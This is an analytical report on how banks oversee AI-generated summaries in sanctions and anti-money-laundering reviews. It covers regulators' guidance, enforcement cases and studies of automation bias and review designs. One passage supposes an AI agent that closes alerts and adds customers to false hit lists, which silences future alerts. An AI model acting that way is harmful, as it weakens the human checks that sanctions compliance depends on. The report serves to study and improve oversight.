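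The guidance defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. If an American bank copied OCBC's system for finding money mules, the guidance would cover the statistical model that scores each customer, but not the language model that writes the narrative for the analyst. It would also exclude older screening software that only follows fixed rules.

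This exclusion is defensible because a summary, unlike a risk score, has no single number that a bank can compare with what later turned out to be true. Guidance written for scores might have led banks to test only whether each sentence was accurate, which would miss omissions such as the share transfer on page 83. Still, American banks now have less official advice on testing the summaries their analysts read than on testing the risk scores that appear beside them.

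The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Banks still have their general legal duties. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, requires a compliance programme with internal controls and independent testing, and sanctions law applies however a bank does its screening. If bad summaries led analysts to clear real matches, an examiner could criticise the programme without mentioning models. In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The request would gather evidence and opinions, but would not itself set how much of a file an analyst has to read.

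### Singapore's draft named the problem

MAS's draft guidelines of 13 November 2025 came closer to addressing over-reliance on AI. *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026), by the legal technology company Lexplosion Solutions, reports that the draft expected human oversight to take account of automation bias and decision fatigue, the decline in people's judgement after many decisions in a row. It also expected firms to document when people intervened, although a month without interventions doesn't show whether anybody checked the summaries. According to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*, staff had to be able to supervise the AI and step in when necessary, which takes real authority as well as technical understanding.

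These expectations could change how a bank runs its compliance team. An inspector concerned about decision fatigue might ask how many files an analyst closes in a day and whether the error rate rises in the afternoon. The inspector could also test whether analysts have "real authority". An analyst with a quota of 40 files is allowed to spend an hour on the shareholder case, but may not feel free to do so if the manager only counts closed files.

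MAS issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026). *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker, describes the 2027 requirements as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 requirements as covering capability and controls over the AI's life cycle. The draft guidelines put human oversight among the life-cycle controls. If the final version does the same, banks have until October 2028 to deal with automation bias, almost three years after MAS first raised it.

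The draft proposed a single 12-month transition period. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for banks and other financial firms in Asia, didn't object to that period if MAS supplied checklists and templates, but recommended a longer or phased timetable. MAS has given firms a phased timetable.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the final guidelines' key expectations as clear accountability, management of risks across the AI's life cycle and from suppliers' AI, and measures in proportion to the risk. These published highlights include no expectation specific to the reviewer. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

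A firm that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS considers compliance with them when it assesses the firm. Firms therefore have considerably more reason to follow them than to follow the American guidance.

### Is a summary of a customer file low-risk?

Where regulators scale their requirements to risk, a bank's obligations depend heavily on how it classifies its summarising tool. The Singapore draft rated AI on its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. ASIFMA objected to complexity, because a simple model can seriously affect clients while a complicated internal tool may do little harm. This is a good objection for AI-generated summaries, because a reviewer may depend completely on even a simple tool.

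Some of ASIFMA's other requests would make it easier for a bank to scrutinise summaries less. It asked MAS to confirm that minimal-risk tools within a business process do not count as high-risk, and gave "extractive tasks" as an example. Extraction means pulling facts out of documents, such as the names of a company's owners. In the shareholder case, the share transfer could be lost at this step. If the bank classed extraction as low-risk and the later risk rating as high-risk, it would test the rating thoroughly but might never notice that the transfer was missing from the information used to produce it.

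The draft also excluded some simple uses of AI, including summarising research papers. ASIFMA found the reasons for this unclear and asked whether firms still had to list excluded tools in their AI inventories. It also argued that risk comes from how a firm uses a model, not from the model itself. By that reasoning, a bank could not justify extending the exclusion to customer files on the grounds that the same software can summarise both. An analyst who reads a poor summary of a customer file may open an account for a front company, which is more serious than misunderstanding a research paper.

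### Jersey's worked example

The Jersey Financial Services Commission (JFSC) offers the most practical guidance. Its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector*, published in July 2026, explains how existing duties apply when a firm uses AI and creates no new requirements. For due diligence, sanctions screening and transaction monitoring, the JFSC asks for human review in proportion to the risk, and says that a person should remain responsible for final decisions in higher-risk cases.

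One of its scenarios is close to the shareholder case. A firm uses an AI tool to review the documents of a prospective customer. The tool points out missing information, unusual documents and possible red flags, and the firm makes the final decision. The JFSC considers that this may be appropriate if the firm takes eight precautions:

- approve this use of the tool through its normal governance process;
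- enter the tool in a register of AI systems;
- test it against cases with known red flags;
- keep sanctions lists and other reference data current;
- send higher-risk cases to someone with suitable skills;
- record the main inputs, the outputs and any human overrides;
- have a fallback if a supplier's service fails;
- keep a competent person responsible for unusual or high-impact cases.

The third precaution would help a lot in the shareholder case if the test set included a sale of shares shortly before a sanctions listing. The bank would then learn, before relying on the tool for real customers, that the tool leaves out such sales.

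The fifth works only if someone or something recognises that a case is higher-risk. If the tool omits the share transfer, the file looks like a simple name match and may go to a junior analyst or get no review. A bank can reduce this problem by routing cases on facts that don't depend on the summary, such as any match between a shareholder's name and the sanctions list.

None of the eight items tests the reviewer, so a firm could satisfy them all with a tool that performs well on known cases and an analyst who accepts whatever it writes.

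In another scenario, a supplier's AI service stops working, so no red flags appear, and the firm continues to take on customers as normal. This is an omission error by a whole department. The JFSC suggests pausing or limiting new business, or reviewing the documents by hand, until the service is back.

The guidance also has a "materiality ladder", which ranks uses of AI by the harm they could do. AI belongs on the medium level if it informs decisions but does not determine material outcomes "without meaningful human review". The rating is partly circular, because it affects how strong the controls are but depends on whether human review is meaningful. A bank might put its summarising tool on the medium level because analysts review every case. But if those analysts have stopped opening the files, the tool in effect determines the outcomes and belongs on a higher level with stronger controls.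 The bank can't know which level is right until it has checked how its analysts work.

The JFSC also tells firms to monitor false negatives, the real problems that a system misses. To do that, a bank would have to reopen a sample of cleared cases.

### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, which the Act calls automation bias. The article singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, a description that fits AI-generated summaries well.

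Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses has no entry for money-laundering or sanctions checks by private firms. The nearest entry covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but exempts tools for detecting financial fraud. Another covers law enforcement, but only by public bodies or on their behalf. A bank that uses AI to summarise customer files for its own review therefore probably falls outside Article 14, though it could be covered if it used the same system to decide who gets a loan.

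The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses until December 2027 at the latest.

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, most of which applies from 10 July 2027, is less famous but matters more for compliance review. It allows firms to use AI in decisions about customers, but a decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to make the checks on them lighter or stricter, needs "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that it is accurate and appropriate. The customer can also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

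The regulation doesn't say how much of a file a person has to read for the intervention to be meaningful, but its stated purpose gives some guidance. A reviewer with only the summary can judge whether "clear" follows from the two birth years, but not whether it is accurate, because that depends on page 83. A bank whose reviewers never open the source documents would find it hard to show that their intervention served this purpose. It's also not clear that the requirement covers closing a routine alert about an existing customer's payment.

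EU data protection law restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally makes the final decision. By analogy, a customer whom a bank refused because of an AI recommendation might argue that the decision was automated, whoever signed it. The trading company in the shareholder case could not use that argument, because data protection law protects individuals.

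| Regime | What it asks of human review | Legal force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance | Nothing for generative AI or agents | Not enforceable | April 2026 |
| Singapore guidelines | In the draft, oversight that allows for automation bias and decision fatigue | Supervisory expectation | October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Jersey guidance | Review in proportion to risk, with a person responsible for higher-risk decisions | Advice on existing duties | July 2026 |
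| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Awareness of automation bias | Law, but probably not for private firms' financial crime checks | Originally August 2026; postponement proposed |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation | Meaningful intervention in decisions about customers | Law | July 2027 |

### A £160,000 fine for a missed name

The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the British finance ministry, fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 in a sanctions case made public in January 2026. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) details what happened over 18 days and shows how software and staff can both fail on the same customer.

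On 6 February 2023, a British citizen whom Britain had added to its sanctions list in December 2020 opened a current account at Halifax, a trading division of Bank of Scotland. The UK passport the customer presented spelled the name differently from the list. The forename had one changed letter and one extra letter, the surname had one changed letter, and the middle name was missing. The changed letters are common alternatives in English spellings of Russian names.

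The bank's screening software raised no alert, for two reasons according to OFSI. The software could not reconcile the changed letters, and the bank had not added spelling variants to its sanctions data, either from a commercial supplier or by its own efforts. OFSI says that fixing either problem might have prevented the failure.

The next day, a different check produced an alert. The bank also screened customers against a commercial list of politically exposed persons, which included the spelling in the passport. The bank therefore had the variant in one system, while another system failed because it lacked that spelling.

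Nobody started to review that alert until 20 February. The reviewer searched for adverse news by hand and found that the customer was a sanctioned person. But the EU had removed the customer from its list, and the reviewer mistakenly concluded that Britain had too. The bank's instructions for these reviews did not tell staff to send every possible sanctions connection to a sanctions team, so the account stayed open. The bank restricted it on 24 February, after an internal investigation of a related account identified the customer.

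By then, the bank had processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39, made up of four credits totalling £76,000 and 20 debits totalling £1,383.39. Of the credits, £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February, when the bank already had the information it needed to stop the money coming in. Only the other £1,000 came in because of the software's failure and the wait for a review.

The reviewer in effect read "removed from the EU list" as "no longer sanctioned". A language model could lose the same qualification when condensing several news articles, and a reviewer who saw only "formerly sanctioned" would have little reason to check the British list. A rule to escalate every possible sanctions connection prevents the harm in both situations, because nobody has to interpret the listing correctly before a specialist sees it. Anthropic's instruction file for customer checks contains such a rule for sanctions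 hits. The rule creates extra work for the sanctions team, but alerts about prominent people that also turn up sanctions news are probably much rarer than ordinary name matches.

OFSI treated the missing instruction as an aggravating factor. The bank's general training required staff to escalate sanctions queries, but OFSI found the material out of date because it did not reflect the risks that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Other aggravating factors were the repeated payments, the amount that reached the sanctioned person, and the bank's failure to use spelling data it already had. The only mitigating factor was that the banking group reported the breach promptly and voluntarily.

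OFSI halved the fine because of that report. The penalty would otherwise have been £320,000, about four times the value of the payments. OFSI had first proposed £175,000 and lowered the figure after considering the group's arguments. The legal maximum was £1 million.

OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) presents the case as a lesson for other firms about screening, escalation and training. In the penalty notice, OFSI says that automated screening has inherent risks and that firms need explicit procedures for when it fails. OFSI doesn't require firms to buy commercial lists, but it expects firms with greater exposure to sanctions to improve their lists in some way.

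A law firm's summary of the case is itself misleading. BCLP's *New OFSI Decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* (2026) says that the bank discovered the breaches through the alert about a politically exposed person, after which a manual review identified the customer. According to OFSI's notice, staff found the listing during that review, but misread it and left the account open. Someone who read only the briefing would think that the human check had worked, and could draw the wrong lesson about what to fix.

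### Other ways in which screening has failed

BCLP also describes an American case in which an earlier decision prevented later alerts. Many institutions keep a "false hit list" of customers who resemble sanctioned people, so that the software stops raising alerts about them. One institution put a customer who was under sanctions on its list while a government licence allowed it to deal with them. When the licence expired, the customer stayed on the list, and the institution kept doing business with them without permission. The US Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces American sanctions, took action against the institution and later warned that such lists become unreliable unless firms review them regularly.

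An AI agent that closes alerts could create the same problem much faster. If it closes the shareholder alert because the birth years differ and adds the shareholder to a false hit list, the bank may receive no alert when the ownership changes again. BCLP recommends reviewing the entry after any meaningful change in the customer's details, including ownership, and checking that old entries don't suppress alerts when the authorities add new names to the sanctions list.

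In another American case, managers limited what reviewers could see. U.S. Bank agreed in 2018 to pay $613 million in penalties after authorities found that it had capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software to match the number of staff available. The bank's own tests of transactions just below the cut-off for alerts had shown that many were suspicious, but it stopped the tests instead of lowering the cut-off. In 2020, the US Treasury's financial crime unit fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

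Banks that adopt AI to save reviewers' time could unintentionally repeat this mistake. If an AI agent closes enough alerts to clear the backlog, staffing again determines how much risk people examine. The U.S. Bank case suggests that regulators will be particularly hard on a bank that tests what its system leaves out, finds problems and then stops testing.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling Bank £29 million in 2024, partly because its sanctions screening had checked customers against only a fraction of the full list since 2017. Starling's reviewers could not have caught the missed matches by reading more carefully, because the missing names generated no alerts. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary is in much the same position if the tool received only part of the file.

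None of these four cases was about an AI-generated summary. OFSI's notice doesn't mention one, and the Bank of Scotland payments took place less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. U.S. Bank's alert caps long predate ChatGPT. The failures were in lists, rules, alert settings and ordinary human judgement, and the cases apply to AI-generated summaries only by analogy.

Penalties are also slow to reveal problems with new technology. Almost three years passed between the Bank of Scotland payments and the public notice. If OFSI took as long over a breach caused by a summary in December 2026, the public would hear of it in late 2029. OFSI's Bank of Scotland notice attributes the misreading of the listing to "human error" without describing what the reviewer had on the screen, and a future notice could do the same for an analyst who had trusted a wrong summary, leaving the summary unmentioned.

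### Who is liable when due diligence relies on AI?

Manufacturers and exporters often buy due diligence as a finished report. Suppose a British manufacturer wants to pay a foreign distributor, and its due diligence supplier uses an AI tool to check the distributor's documents. The tool's output is "no sanctions concerns", but it has missed that someone on a sanctions list owns the distributor, and the manufacturer makes the payment.

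OFSI can fine the manufacturer without proving that it knew or had reason to suspect who owned the distributor. This strict liability has applied to civil fines for breaches of British financial sanctions since June 2022. What the manufacturer knew can still affect how seriously OFSI views the case, so an honest mistake after careful checks should lead to a smaller fine, or perhaps none. But the manufacturer can't count on avoiding a fine by showing that it believed the report. A criminal conviction is harder to obtain, because prosecutors must prove knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect.

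The manufacturer also cannot pass responsibility for the breach on to the supplier. In the Bank of Scotland case, the parent company ran the compliance functions, but OFSI held the bank responsible because the bank had processed the payments. OFSI said it would treat the conduct of any outside compliance function as that of the firm that committed the breach. BCLP concludes that a firm can outsource the work but not the accountability. If an AI supplier's tool ignores unreadable pages, OFSI could apply the same reasoning and treat that as the customer's own poor control.

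The notice is also relevant to documents that nobody has read. OFSI criticised the bank for failing to catch a spelling held in another of its systems, although no employee appears to have made the connection before 20 February. By the same logic, a bank that cleared the shareholder alert would struggle to argue that it lacked the information on page 83, because the registry extract was in its file and the bank had chosen a tool that left it out. This inference rests on one case about spelling data, and OFSI might be more lenient about one page among 140 than about a list that a bank could have loaded into its software.

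Financial firms would like suppliers to carry more of this risk. In its response to MAS, ASIFMA argued that suppliers should remain accountable for the parts of an AI system they control, and complained that suppliers often change their products without telling customers. The complaint is fair, but Lexplosion Solutions reports that the Singapore draft kept the responsibility with the financial institution. Under the draft, firms would also be expected to test a supplier's AI on their own data, and to do extra testing where the supplier disclosed too little. A firm can try to recover its losses under the contract, but suppliers commonly limit their liability.

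A company that buys another company has more to lose than one that pays a single distributor. Its advisers may have to review thousands of contracts in a few weeks, which makes AI-generated summaries attractive. If the buyer acquires the shares, the target company keeps its old liabilities, so a breach that the summaries missed can reduce the value of the purchase. If the target keeps paying a sanctioned supplier after the purchase, each payment is a new breach. These breaches stand even if the seller has to compensate the buyer for false assurances in the contract.

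Corruption law puts more weight on how a company carried out its checks. Under Britain's Bribery Act, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it, such as a sales agent, pays a bribe to win it business. It has a defence if it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. AI-generated summaries that a reviewer approved within a minute each would be poor evidence of such procedures. A record that the reviewer opened the agent's ownership documents and asked why the commission was so high would be much better.

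In September 2024, the US Justice Department added AI to its published guidance for prosecutors assessing companies' compliance programmes. Among other things, prosecutors ask what baseline of human decision-making a company uses to assess its AI, and how it monitors and enforces accountability for the AI's use. To answer the first question, a company would need to know how often its reviewers were right without the tool. Many companies that have already switched to AI-generated summaries may never have measured this.

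## Which ways of presenting the case keep the reviewer's judgement independent?

A bank can change how its reviewers decide by changing the screen they work from. The tool can hold back its summary until the reviewer has made a provisional decision, or leave out the recommendation. It can link each claim to a passage in the file, separate the evidence for and against, and list what it didn't check. The bank can also ask reviewers for a written reason when they agree with the tool, not only when they disagree. Most tests of these designs come from medicine, fact-checking and online experiments, where people usually had all the evidence in front of them. A compliance reviewer may have 140 pages to search, which affects how much work the designs take and which errors they can help catch.

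### Deciding before the summary appears

A reviewer who has already written "escalate, ask who paid for the shares" can compare that decision with the tool's. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes people think before they continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

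*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the usual starting point for decisions made with AI. In its experiment, online workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

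When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share of right answers on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI got 49% right, so the designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all questions, including those the AI got right, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy. The three designs did about equally well, and the main results pool them, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

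Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it, though neither difference was statistically significant. The dislike that later papers often mention was therefore fairly mild, at least in a 15-minute task. People who trusted the AI more, or wanted to use it more, did worse when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to choose a design based on what analysts like.

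Later experiments partly support having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people in Spain judged criminal cases from witness statements, with an AI assessment that was wrong in one case out of three. Their judgements were less accurate when they saw the wrong assessment before giving their own. The study provides less evidence about what happens when the AI disagrees with a decision someone has already made.

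*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested whether making a provisional diagnosis before seeing an AI's advice reduces the AI's influence. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. Deciding first therefore reduced the AI's influence, but it also made the radiologists very hard to persuade. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. That was about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate (94% against 90%). They also found its advice less useful than the first group did.

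A reviewer who expects another false match might provisionally clear a case and then ignore the tool's correct recommendation to escalate it. A bank could reduce this risk by sending a case to a second person whenever the reviewer's provisional decision differs from the tool's recommendation.

Deciding first took the radiologists no extra time. Their median was 139 seconds per image, compared with 152 for those who saw the flags immediately. Banks are unlikely to see the same result, because a radiologist has to look at the X-ray either way, while a compliance reviewer with a summary can skip the file. A reviewer who has to make a provisional decision from the evidence must read at least part of it, so the tool saves less time.

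Other studies found that forcing designs don't work or backfire. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric violence risk, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions work in which such designs made automation bias worse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that they reduce over-reliance without making people better at judging when to rely on the AI. Similarly, deciding first made the radiologists less likely to follow the advice, whether it was good or bad.

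A 2026 paper, *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, proposes hiding the language model's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence considered and a confidence level from 0 to 100. Recording the evidence seems especially useful, because a provisional "clear" based only on two birth years would show that the reviewer hadn't considered ownership. The paper leaves open whether recording a judgement first reduces harmful reliance or just reinforces the person's own mistake.

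### Evidence without a recommendation

If the tool never gives a verdict such as "clear", the reviewer has no conclusion to accept. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes this approach, called "evaluative AI", as giving evidence for and against a possible answer and leaving the judgement to the person.

The best test is Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment. People using this design had a threshold close to that of people without AI, but they took about two-thirds longer than with a recommendation alone.

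One group had both a recommendation and tools for exploring other interpretations. The group's threshold still moved by 0.21, about as far as with the recommendation alone. A bank that leaves "likely false match, clear" at the top of the screen and adds an "explore the evidence" button below may therefore do very little to keep the reviewer's judgement independent.

The effect of recommendations also grew with use. People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds further between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles, while those who only explored the evidence didn't. Twenty puzzles are weak evidence of what happens over a year of alerts, but a compliance reviewer gets far more practice with a tool than these participants did.

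*PaperTrail* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, removing the answer reduced over-reliance, but it often took people longer and didn't consistently make them better at choosing when to rely on the AI. Removing the answer also doesn't correct a slanted selection of facts, such as a summary that gives only the two birth years.

### Do explanations and citations reduce over-reliance?

Many products show the tool's reasons and sources so that reviewers can check them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe people as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, so they would use an explanation to check an answer if it saved them enough work. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort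 than solving the task. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone, because most explanations don't let anyone verify the answer.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of helping people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The 162 participants, members of the American public, judged 15 answers. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw three passages chosen by a search program, and the third read a language model's explanation.

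| Shown with each answer | Time per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with the explanation caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either other group. A manager who looked only at accuracy and speed might well have chosen to provide the explanation.

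The comparison put explanations at some disadvantage, because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. But a compliance tool that writes "likely false match" and then gives its reasons does much the same thing. By the same calculation, people who saw the passages rejected about 16% of the correct answers, against 9% for people with the full article. In a bank, that would mean more needless escalations. Passages also seemed to work less well than the full article for answers that combined several facts, although that difference could be due to chance.

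A citation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. They also judged whether the sources it cited supported its answer. When they thought at least one did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The study didn't assign supporting sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may have been more plausible to begin with. Still, these physicians had looked at the sources, as a bank hopes its reviewers will.

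Results from other studies are mixed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations were associated with less over-reliance. In a fact-checking study reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that the most detailed display raised the rate of appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9% because people followed correct advice more often, but they got no better at telling it from wrong advice.

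Citations seem to help when checking is easy, but only if the source can show that the answer is wrong. For example, a link from "born in 1973" to the passport would let a reviewer catch a misread digit in seconds.

Links can't reveal the omitted share transfer, and searching for extra passages may not help either. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the search program looked for paragraphs that shared words with the AI's answer. A search based on "the dates of birth differ" would find the passport and the sanctions list again but would probably miss page 83.

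### A framework that separates supporting, contradicting and missing evidence

Torres and colleagues' framework for money-laundering alerts combines several of these designs. It first divides everything the model may use into evidence items, each with an identifier, a source type, a date and a label showing who may see it. The items include the bank's policies, the customer's profile, the rule that triggered the alert, the relevant transactions and similar past cases.

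For each alert, the software first filters the items by facts such as customer and time window. It then ranks the remaining items by relevance to the alert and fills a fixed quota for each type of evidence. The quotas stop 30 similar transactions from crowding out the one customer record that explains them. The software also removes near-duplicates and gives priority to the latest version of each policy.

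The language model receives only this bundle. It must return:

- a recommendation to dismiss, monitor or escalate, with a level of confidence;
- the identifiers of the evidence that supports the recommendation;
- separately, the evidence that contradicts it or is missing;
- a short rationale with a citation in every paragraph;
- suggested next steps, such as a request for more documents.

A program then checks that each cited item exists and that amounts, dates and their order match the evidence. If it finds errors, it sends them back to the model to correct in a new version.

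Correct citations don't prove that the model used the evidence it cites. The framework tests this with counterfactual checks, which change the case slightly and see whether the recommendation changes too. In the paper's notation, the check looks for a small edit δ to an alert a such that:

f(a ⊕ δ) ≠ f(a)

Here f is the recommendation and a ⊕ δ is the alert after the edit. Suppose the model recommends "escalate" because a customer made ten cash deposits just below a reporting limit. If the edit replaces these with ordinary deposits, the recommendation should change. The edit also has to matter under a separate set of rules or a simple scoring model, and the model's new rationale has to fit the new facts.

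A second check is to remove an important piece of evidence and run the model again. If the model still cites the missing evidence, or reaches the same conclusion for the same reasons, the original conclusion probably did not depend on it.

The evaluation used artificial data, mainly a public set of 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions modelled on confidential records from the bank Spar Nord. Torres and colleagues trained on the earliest 70% of alerts and tested on the latest 20%.

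| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With counterfactual checks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Citations that refer to a real item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Rationale sentences supported by the cited evidence | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Alerts with a valid edit that changes the outcome | 28% | 41% | 58% |
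| Correct response when evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Errors in amounts or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented policies | 14% | 5% | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from retrieving evidence, and the counterfactual checks added a smaller gain. Simple rules found 78% of the suspicious alerts, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were suspicious. For every 100 suspicious alerts, the rules would produce about 355 needless escalations. The full framework would produce about 67, but it would miss three more suspicious alerts than the rules.

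The framework still missed a quarter of suspicious alerts, and about one in eight sentences in its rationales lacked support. The measure of support is lenient, because a sentence counts as supported if the cited item contains the same names and numbers, even if the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The paper doesn't name the two language models it used, and it refers to a counterfactual protocol in a section that doesn't exist, so other researchers would struggle to repeat the work.

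The evaluation involved no human reviewers, so it can't show whether separating the evidence helps an analyst disagree with a wrong recommendation. Torres and colleagues leave expert review and trials on real alerts to future work. The framework also gives a recommendation, and in the word-puzzle experiment a recommendation was enough to shift people's thresholds even when they could explore alternatives.

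Counterfactual checks, like citations, don't reveal evidence the model ignored. They start from the evidence the model cites, so if it ignored page 83, nobody will remove page 83 to see whether the output changes. The list of missing evidence is more promising. The paper describes a test of whether the model reports gaps when its evidence is incomplete, but gives no result for it.

### Recording what was missed and why the reviewer agreed

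Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, recommends that every report by an AI agent name what the agent did not verify. The idea is appealing in compliance because it would show reviewers omissions that are otherwise invisible. However, it has not been tested in a controlled study, and a model can list only the gaps it detects. A model that treated the registry extract as unimportant wouldn't report it as missing.

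The bank's software should therefore build the list itself. It can compare the file's index with the pages the summary cites, add any pages it couldn't read, and take failed registry searches from the system log. The reviewer would then see "registry extract, page 83: not cited" even if the model had classed the page as irrelevant. This adds almost no reading time when the list is short.

Requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing should remove some of the pressure to agree, because people in the greenhouse gas experiment objected less often when objecting took extra work. At two minutes each, writing reasons for 40 files a day would take 80 minutes.

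The reason also has to be specific to the case. Lumbroso proposes that reviewers record, for each important decision, the condition under which it would have gone the other way. A reviewer might write, "Clear, because the birth years differ. I would escalate if the shares had come from the listed person." A colleague could check that against the file and find page 83. But this only works if the reviewer thinks of the ownership question. "I would escalate if the birth years matched" is equally true but useless, and reviewers may be pasting it into every case within a few weeks.

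No study seems to have directly tested having reviewers write down their reasons for agreeing. In a related experiment, Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before accepting the work, participants either answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, considered what would happen if a step changed, did both, or did neither.

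People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against people who answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the result reversed, and the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions questions than with no questions. The researchers conclude that the assumptions questions worked best, but the evidence is too mixed for a bank to rely on. It does suggest that answering a question isn't enough to make people find the error.

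### What three months of use showed

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). Each week, every tutor read at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on how the assistant had behaved.

The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' past feedback to change the assistant's instructions, so that the tutors could see their feedback having an effect.

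The changes had mixed success. Tutors liked choosing which conversations to read, and said that sharing them created a sense of community. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. Yet all but one also rated the work as no more sociable than before, or less so, and tutors still doubted whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues think a better interface can't remove that doubt if people never see the effects of their interventions.

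The study didn't measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, and eight tutors are too few for firm conclusions. But compliance reviewers do similar work and seldom hear what happened to a case after they escalated it. A bank could have investigators tell them the outcome. It should be more careful about letting reviewers choose their cases, because a daily quota gives them a strong incentive to leave long files for colleagues.

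### The shareholder case under two designs

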